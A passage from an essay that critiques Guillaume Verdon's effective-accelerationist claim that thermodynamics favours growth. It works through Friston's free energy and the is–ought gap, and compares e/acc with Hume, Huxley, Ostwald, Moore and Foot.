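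Verdon's slogan for the link between speed and survival is "accelerate or die". His example is an asteroid that an advanced civilisation deflects and a stagnant one fails to notice. This benefit of technology is real but not urgent. An asteroid a kilometre across hits Earth about once in 500,000 years, so delaying defences by a century exposes people to about a 1 in 5,000 chance of such an impact. If hurrying raised the risk that people destroy themselves over that century by more than this, it would do more harm than good on this count. Whether acceleration makes civilisation last longer therefore depends on how dangerous the new technologies are, which is what he and Leahy disagreed about.

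Near the end of the interview, Verdon named another candidate, intelligence. He said that a civilisation's intelligence is its wattage multiplied by its intelligence per watt, and that having more of it is "the ultimate good". His company hopes to increase intelligence per watt 10,000-fold. If energy use stayed the same, that would multiply the civilisation's intelligence by 10,000 without changing its Kardashev rank. A more efficient computer would be pointless to someone who wanted the fastest possible dissipation, unless its owners ran many more of them.

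### Friston's free energy

Verdon cited Karl Friston in support of the link between persistence and energy. He told Hsu that systems adapt to predict their surroundings so that they can persist, and that Friston's work shows this is "correlated with" capturing and burning more free energy. But Friston's variational free energy is measured in units of information, not joules. The physicist Sean Carroll, introducing an interview with Friston in Preposterous Universe's *Karl Friston on Brains, Predictions, and Free Energy*, remarked that many people in neuroscience, machine learning, biology and physics have trouble working out what the theory is about.

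The definition itself is short. Let o be what an agent observes, s the hidden state of the world that caused it, p the agent's model of how the two go together, and q(s) its current belief about s. Then

F = average over q of [ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

Variational free energy is never less than the surprise of the observation, −ln p(o), and equals it only when q is the best belief the model allows.

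Someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of rain and then sees a wet pavement. In their model, the pavement is wet 90 per cent of the time when it rains and 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't. The overall probability of a wet pavement is therefore 0.26, and the surprise is −ln 0.26, or 1.35. If they keep their belief in rain at 20 per cent, their variational free energy, F, is 1.86. If they raise it to 69 per cent, as they should, F falls to its minimum of 1.35. This change of belief minimises F without capturing any fuel.

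The shared name has a mathematical basis. Both quantities take the form of an average energy minus an entropy, although in F, −ln p(o, s) takes the place of energy. If p were the distribution of a physical system in equilibrium at temperature T, multiplying F by kT would give the Helmholtz free energy, apart from a constant. But someone's expectations about rain are not the equilibrium distribution of the molecules in their brain. Thermodynamics also requires that erasing one bit of information at room temperature dissipate at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J, but that minimum does not determine how much energy the thinker will go on to gather.

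To connect the two, Verdon would have to show that systems which predict better also capture more energy than they use in predicting, and that capturing more energy makes them last longer. The first is often true. For example, a fox that can predict where rabbits will be eats better. The second is much less reliable. A date seed from the ancient fortress of Masada sprouted in 2005 after surviving for about 2,000 years on almost no energy, and bears hibernate to survive the winter on less energy. Minimising surprise does not by itself require growth either, since an animal in a dark, quiet room receives few surprises. Friston's usual answer is that an animal expects to be fed, so hunger would eventually drive it out, but this explains why it looks for enough food, not why it would want ever more.

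Friston's framework is also disputed. New Books Network's *Kathryn Nave, "A Drive to Survive"* summarises a 2025 book in which Nave argues that the framework does not adequately explain living organisms. Verdon told Hsu that he had teamed up with people from Friston's lab and hoped to formalise his ideas in peer-reviewed papers. Such a paper would have to state which free energy each equation uses and derive a rate of energy capture from a theory about prediction.

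## Whether physics can tell us what to value

Even if Verdon settled on one measure of growth and proved that physical law favours civilisations that score highly on it, it would not follow that anyone should help them grow. Leahy raised this objection in the 2024 debate on Machine Learning Street Talk.

### Leahy's objection

According to a viewer's paraphrase in *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, Leahy said that he valued puppies, happiness and friendship, not just growth. Verdon asked why he liked friendship and suggested that evolution had hard-coded it in humans. Leahy then accused him of mixing "is" and "ought", which the viewer thought was unfair. The viewer has a point about that remark alone, because there is nothing wrong with explaining where a liking comes from. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that friendship matters only as a means to whatever evolution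 selected it for. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but couples who use contraception are not mistaken in wanting sex without having children.

The companion episode, which Machine Learning Street Talk released in April 2024, lists among its topics "Hume's Guillotine", another name for the is–ought gap, and the need to distinguish epistemological, decision-theoretic and aesthetic aspects of morality. In the usual sense of these words, epistemology concerns what is true and decision theory concerns which action best serves a given goal. That leaves the choice of goals to aesthetics, or what a person finds worth wanting. People can use thermodynamics to learn what is true and to choose an action, since anyone who plans a power station needs to know what is possible, but it does not determine what the electricity should be used for.

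David Hume described the gap in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He noticed that writers on morality would discuss God or human affairs for a while and then suddenly start using the word "ought", without explaining how it followed from what they had said before. To make the e/acc argument valid, someone has to add a premise:

1. Physical law favours growing civilisations.
2. People should promote whatever physical law favours.
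3. Therefore people should help civilisations grow.

No experiment could support the claim that people should promote whatever physical law favours. The claim is also hard to believe, since physical law favours the rusting of bridges. Verdon could instead assume that growth is good in itself, which is more plausible, but then he no longer needs the physics, because growth would be just as good in a universe where physical law made it rare. Or he could argue that growth leads to something else people already want. Physics would then help show what works, but the value would still come from the people who want the result.

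### The "will of the universe"

Jezos and bayeslord come closest to saying that people should promote what physics favours when they propose to follow the "will of the universe". In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* they also describe e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process". A reader replied in the comments with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines because the universe wills that her nutrients feed younger living things. Jezos and bayeslord could reply that the universe, on their account, favours growing civilisations, and that growing civilisations cure cancer. But if a civilisation could grow faster by refusing to treat anyone too old to work, most people would still want the doctor to treat the patient.

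The biologist T. H. Huxley had made a similar argument at Oxford in 1893, in his lecture "Evolution and Ethics". Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, accepted the science but warned that people wrongly assume "fittest" means "best". If the northern hemisphere froze again, he said, the fittest survivors might be lichens and microscopic algae. He added that the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist does, and concluded that society makes moral progress by combating the "cosmic process" rather than imitating it. That may go too far, because cooperation also evolved. But anyone who wants to encourage cooperation and discourage murder still needs some reason to prefer one natural tendency to the other.

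The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who won the Nobel Prize in 1909, took nearly the opposite advice from the second law. Since usable energy runs down, he argued, people should waste none of it and put it to good use. He called this the "energetic imperative", and he judged cultures by how efficiently they turned raw energy into useful forms. Jezos and bayeslord start from the same law and celebrate matter that converts more free energy into entropy. The law permits both thrift and extravagance, so it can't be the source of either preference. (Verdon's more recent wish for more intelligence per watt is closer to Ostwald.)

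In 1909 the sociologist Max Weber objected that Ostwald, in his theory of culture, was passing off his own ideals as results of natural science. Weber also argued that a machine might use more energy than a hand weaver to make the same cloth, counting the coal, and that manufacturers would still choose the machine if it cost less. Ostwald could not use his energy accounts to show that they were wrong to decide by cost.

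### If growth is inevitable

Verdon told Hsu in the Manifold interview that progress is "inevitable" because it is tied to the arrow of time, and that people "don't actually have the power to stop progress". He also said that he had helped start e/acc as a counterweight to pessimism about AI, and that without one there would have been "pretty bad outcomes". These claims are difficult to reconcile, because inevitable growth would not need advocates. If people can prevent growth, someone has to explain why they should choose it.

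The best reply is that the outcome is fixed but the speed of reaching it is not. Verdon told Hsu that things improve over a long enough period, despite fluctuations, and that people can still decide whether to cause unnecessary suffering in the meantime. Karl Marx wrote similarly in *Capital* (1867) that a society cannot skip the stages of its development but can shorten and ease the birth pangs.

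This is consistent, but it weakens the case for hurrying. Suppose civilisation could last another billion years and every year counts equally. A century's delay would then lose one ten-millionth of the future, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in ten million. Verdon could reply that people alive today count for more, and that some of them will die of diseases that faster progress would have cured. That is a serious argument for speed, but it is based on the value of saving lives and doesn't depend on entropy.

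A future that is certain to arrive may still be bad. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper gave the name "moral futurism" to the belief that whoever is going to win is in the right. Astronomers expect the brightening Sun to make Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, but people don't treat this as a reason to start heating the planet now.

### Growth as a means to survival

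Some of Verdon's replies give people a reason to want growth if they already want themselves or their values to survive. The best known is "accelerate or die". Hsu asked him to imagine that one region slows down AI while another races ahead. They agreed that the faster region would dominate, and Verdon said that the others would get "faded out". In its strongest form, this reply applies to Leahy's values too, because people who care about friendship may have no say in the future if they fall too far behind.

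But a race can be rational for each competitor and still leave all of them worse off. Suppose two blocs each get 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each bloc does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 points instead of 3. A bloc that can't trust its rival has a reason to race, but both have a reason to look for an agreement they can enforce.

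Verdon said in the Manifold interview that even if the United States and China agreed to pause AI, they would secretly carry on. Proper enforcement would require a world government with power over every computer, and he expects such a government to attract people who want power for themselves. These are reasonable worries, but they are about inspections and institutions, and thermodynamics does not help to settle them.

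Verdon's more general reply is that civilisation needs technology to persist. This is his best answer to Leahy, because nearly everyone wants civilisation to persist. It has the form of what Immanuel Kant called a hypothetical imperative: if you want one thing, you should do another. But it also means that people should slow down whenever growth threatens survival, so whether to accelerate AI depends on how dangerous it is.

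However, most people do not want survival under all conditions, and neither does Verdon. He described to Hsu a future in which a world government uses a single AI to manipulate everyone, and said, "I would rather die than let that outcome happen." He predicted that such a regime would stifle progress and could be wiped out by an asteroid, but he also called it "no way to live". That objection is about the quality of people's lives rather than how long civilisation lasts, which suggests that he values freedom for its own sake.

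Verdon also argues that belief in a good future helps to bring it about. He calls a belief that makes itself true a "hyperstition", and he compares it to driving, where the car goes where the driver looks. In AlphaGrowth's transcript, he says the founders wanted to engineer "a viral sort of culture of optimism" for this purpose. Expectations can have such effects. A bank may fail because its customers expect it to, and Verdon says he would never have tried to reinvent the computer chip if he had not been a "slightly insane optimist". He also thinks people who warned about powerful AI gave the leading laboratories the idea of building it.

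Warnings can also prevent what they predict. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to restrict them. Hyperstition is also hard to reconcile with Verdon's claim that progress is inevitable, because it implies that the future depends on what people believe. And since people's beliefs can help bring about a bad future as well as a good one, they still need some way to judge which futures are good.

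### Growth as good in itself

Verdon has two replies that go further and would make persistence, or the energy captured for it, the standard for judging everything else.

Verdon regards pleasure and pain as a "biased and noisy estimator" of persistence, so he concludes that a physical measure would be more objective. He told Hsu that even a break-up hurts because it makes children less likely. His best evidence is that slot machines, TikTok and drugs can produce pleasure without helping people persist. He warns that maximising pleasure would eventually leave everyone blissful in a virtual-reality headset. Many philosophers share this concern. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagined a machine that could provide any experience a person wanted, and argued that people would have good reason not to spend their lives in it.

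This argument counts against caring only about pleasure, which Leahy does not seem to do, since his list also included friendship. It also does not show that persistence is what matters. Bathroom scales that read two kilograms too high are biased because their purpose is to show weight. To call pain a biased estimate of survival, Verdon has to assume that survival is what pain *ought* to measure, which is the point in dispute. One could equally reverse his claim and call survival a noisy estimate of future happiness.

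Almost everyone thinks there is reason to relieve a dying patient's pain with morphine, even though the drug will not prolong her life and the pain no longer warns of anything she could avoid. There would be no such reason if pain mattered only as a signal about survival. Verdon seems to agree in practice. He told Hsu that suffering is "not even an objective thing" in physics, but he also warned that his opponents' policies would cause "a lot of suffering". He called the spread of AI power among many owners "the most moral thing to do" because it would save lives.

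The other reply is that putting humans first resembles putting the Earth at the centre of the universe. Jezos and bayeslord made this comparison in 2022, and Verdon told Hsu that criticising e/acc for not being human-centred enough is like yelling at Galileo. The reply has some force, because people have often denied moral standing to outsiders for reasons that later looked like prejudice. If a machine could suffer, it would be hard to justify ignoring its suffering just because it was made of silicon. Verdon wants a morality that does not depend on what a mind is made of, and Leahy could agree with that.

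Astronomers gave up the Earth-centred system because observations contradicted it. In 1610 Galileo saw that Venus goes through a full set of phases, which the standard version of that system ruled out. No observation could show in the same way that human lives matter less than people think. A view with no human bias would also have no bias in favour of civilisation. Verdon told Hsu that living matter is "extremely rare and it's extremely precious". Physics may support "rare", but "precious" is Verdon's own judgement and doesn't follow from rarity, since any particular arrangement of dust on a shelf is also rare.

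He argues that people wish to preserve humanity because evolution favours creatures that want their genes and ideas to last. That may be true, but evolution also produced the wish to persist, so this explanation gives no reason to trust one wish more than the other.

### Modest and strong claims

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore discussed a similar theory from Herbert Spencer, who had described more evolved conduct as better. Moore replied that one can always meaningfully ask whether something more evolved is also good. If "good" simply meant "more evolved", asking this would be as pointless as asking whether bachelors are unmarried. The same test works for Verdon's claim that more intelligence is "the ultimate good", because making an intelligence larger would not make it better if it spent its time inventing new tortures.

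Moore also found Spencer's claim unclear. Spencer sometimes seemed to treat "more evolved" as the meaning of "better", and sometimes to think that evolution was good because it led to more pleasure. The viewer who accused Verdon of switching between modest and strong claims made much the same complaint, and the Manifold transcript supports it. Verdon first presents intelligence there as a way to solve nuclear fusion and extend people's lives, and later as the ultimate good.

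If Verdon has other basic values too, as that viewer heard him concede, he has to weigh them against one another. No equation in physics determines how much freedom a society should give up to double its energy supply. A commenter on *based beff jezos and the accelerationists* says that Verdon also values consciousness and thinks a world with less of it would be worth less. If so, he would have to regard a galaxy full of unconscious machines as a failure, no matter how much energy they captured.

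Verdon defended acceleration again in March 2026, in the a16z crypto episode *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, prefers "d/acc", a more careful form of acceleration meant to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. According to the episode's chapter list, about 21 minutes concern thermodynamics, entropy and civilisation. a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) lists whether AI progress "can or should be steered" as one of the topics.

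The debate does not seem to have changed Verdon's position on value, since he gave Hsu all of the replies above afterwards, apparently that June. He did say that his views on government had evolved from wanting no centralisation at all to thinking that a few simple controls at the top may be useful, much as a central bank sets an interest rate. But he had already accepted light regulation in February 2024, and he still thinks there should be no regulation for now.

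### Philosophers who deny the gap

Some philosophers think facts and values are less separate than this. John Searle, in "How to Derive 'Ought' from 'Is'" (1964), began with the fact that Jones says he promises to pay Smith five dollars. In ordinary circumstances, Jones has then made a promise. Promising means taking on an obligation, so Jones is under an obligation and, other things being equal, ought to pay. Critics such as R. M. Hare replied that the argument works only for people who already accept the rules of promising. Even if Searle is right, his method relies on something people have done, so Verdon would have to identify an act by which people committed themselves to growth. Nobody has made such a commitment to the universe, though a company's directors may have made one to its shareholders.

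Ethical naturalists hold that goodness is a natural property, which people can investigate much as they investigate health. They answer Moore by pointing out that people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was, so an open question doesn't prove that two things are different. Verdon could likewise argue that goodness will turn out to be the capture of free energy. But chemists could show that H₂O explained how water behaves, and Verdon would have to show that captured energy explains what people recognise as good better than any rival theory does. It already explains badly why giving morphine to the dying is good.

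He would also have to compete with Richard Boyd's naturalist theory in "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988). Boyd thought goodness consists of a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, such as friendship, together with the conditions that help these things support one another.

Philippa Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001) may suit Verdon better. Foot argued that living things can be good or defective examples of their kind. An oak needs deep roots because of how oaks live, and a wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt is defective as a wolf. The manifesto already describes companies and states as "meta-organisms", so Verdon could try to show that a civilisation is a kind of living thing and that a healthy one grows. He would then need to explain why its members should care about its health more than their own. A healthy human body disposes of billions of cells every day, and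 people could reasonably object to a civilisation treating them the same way.
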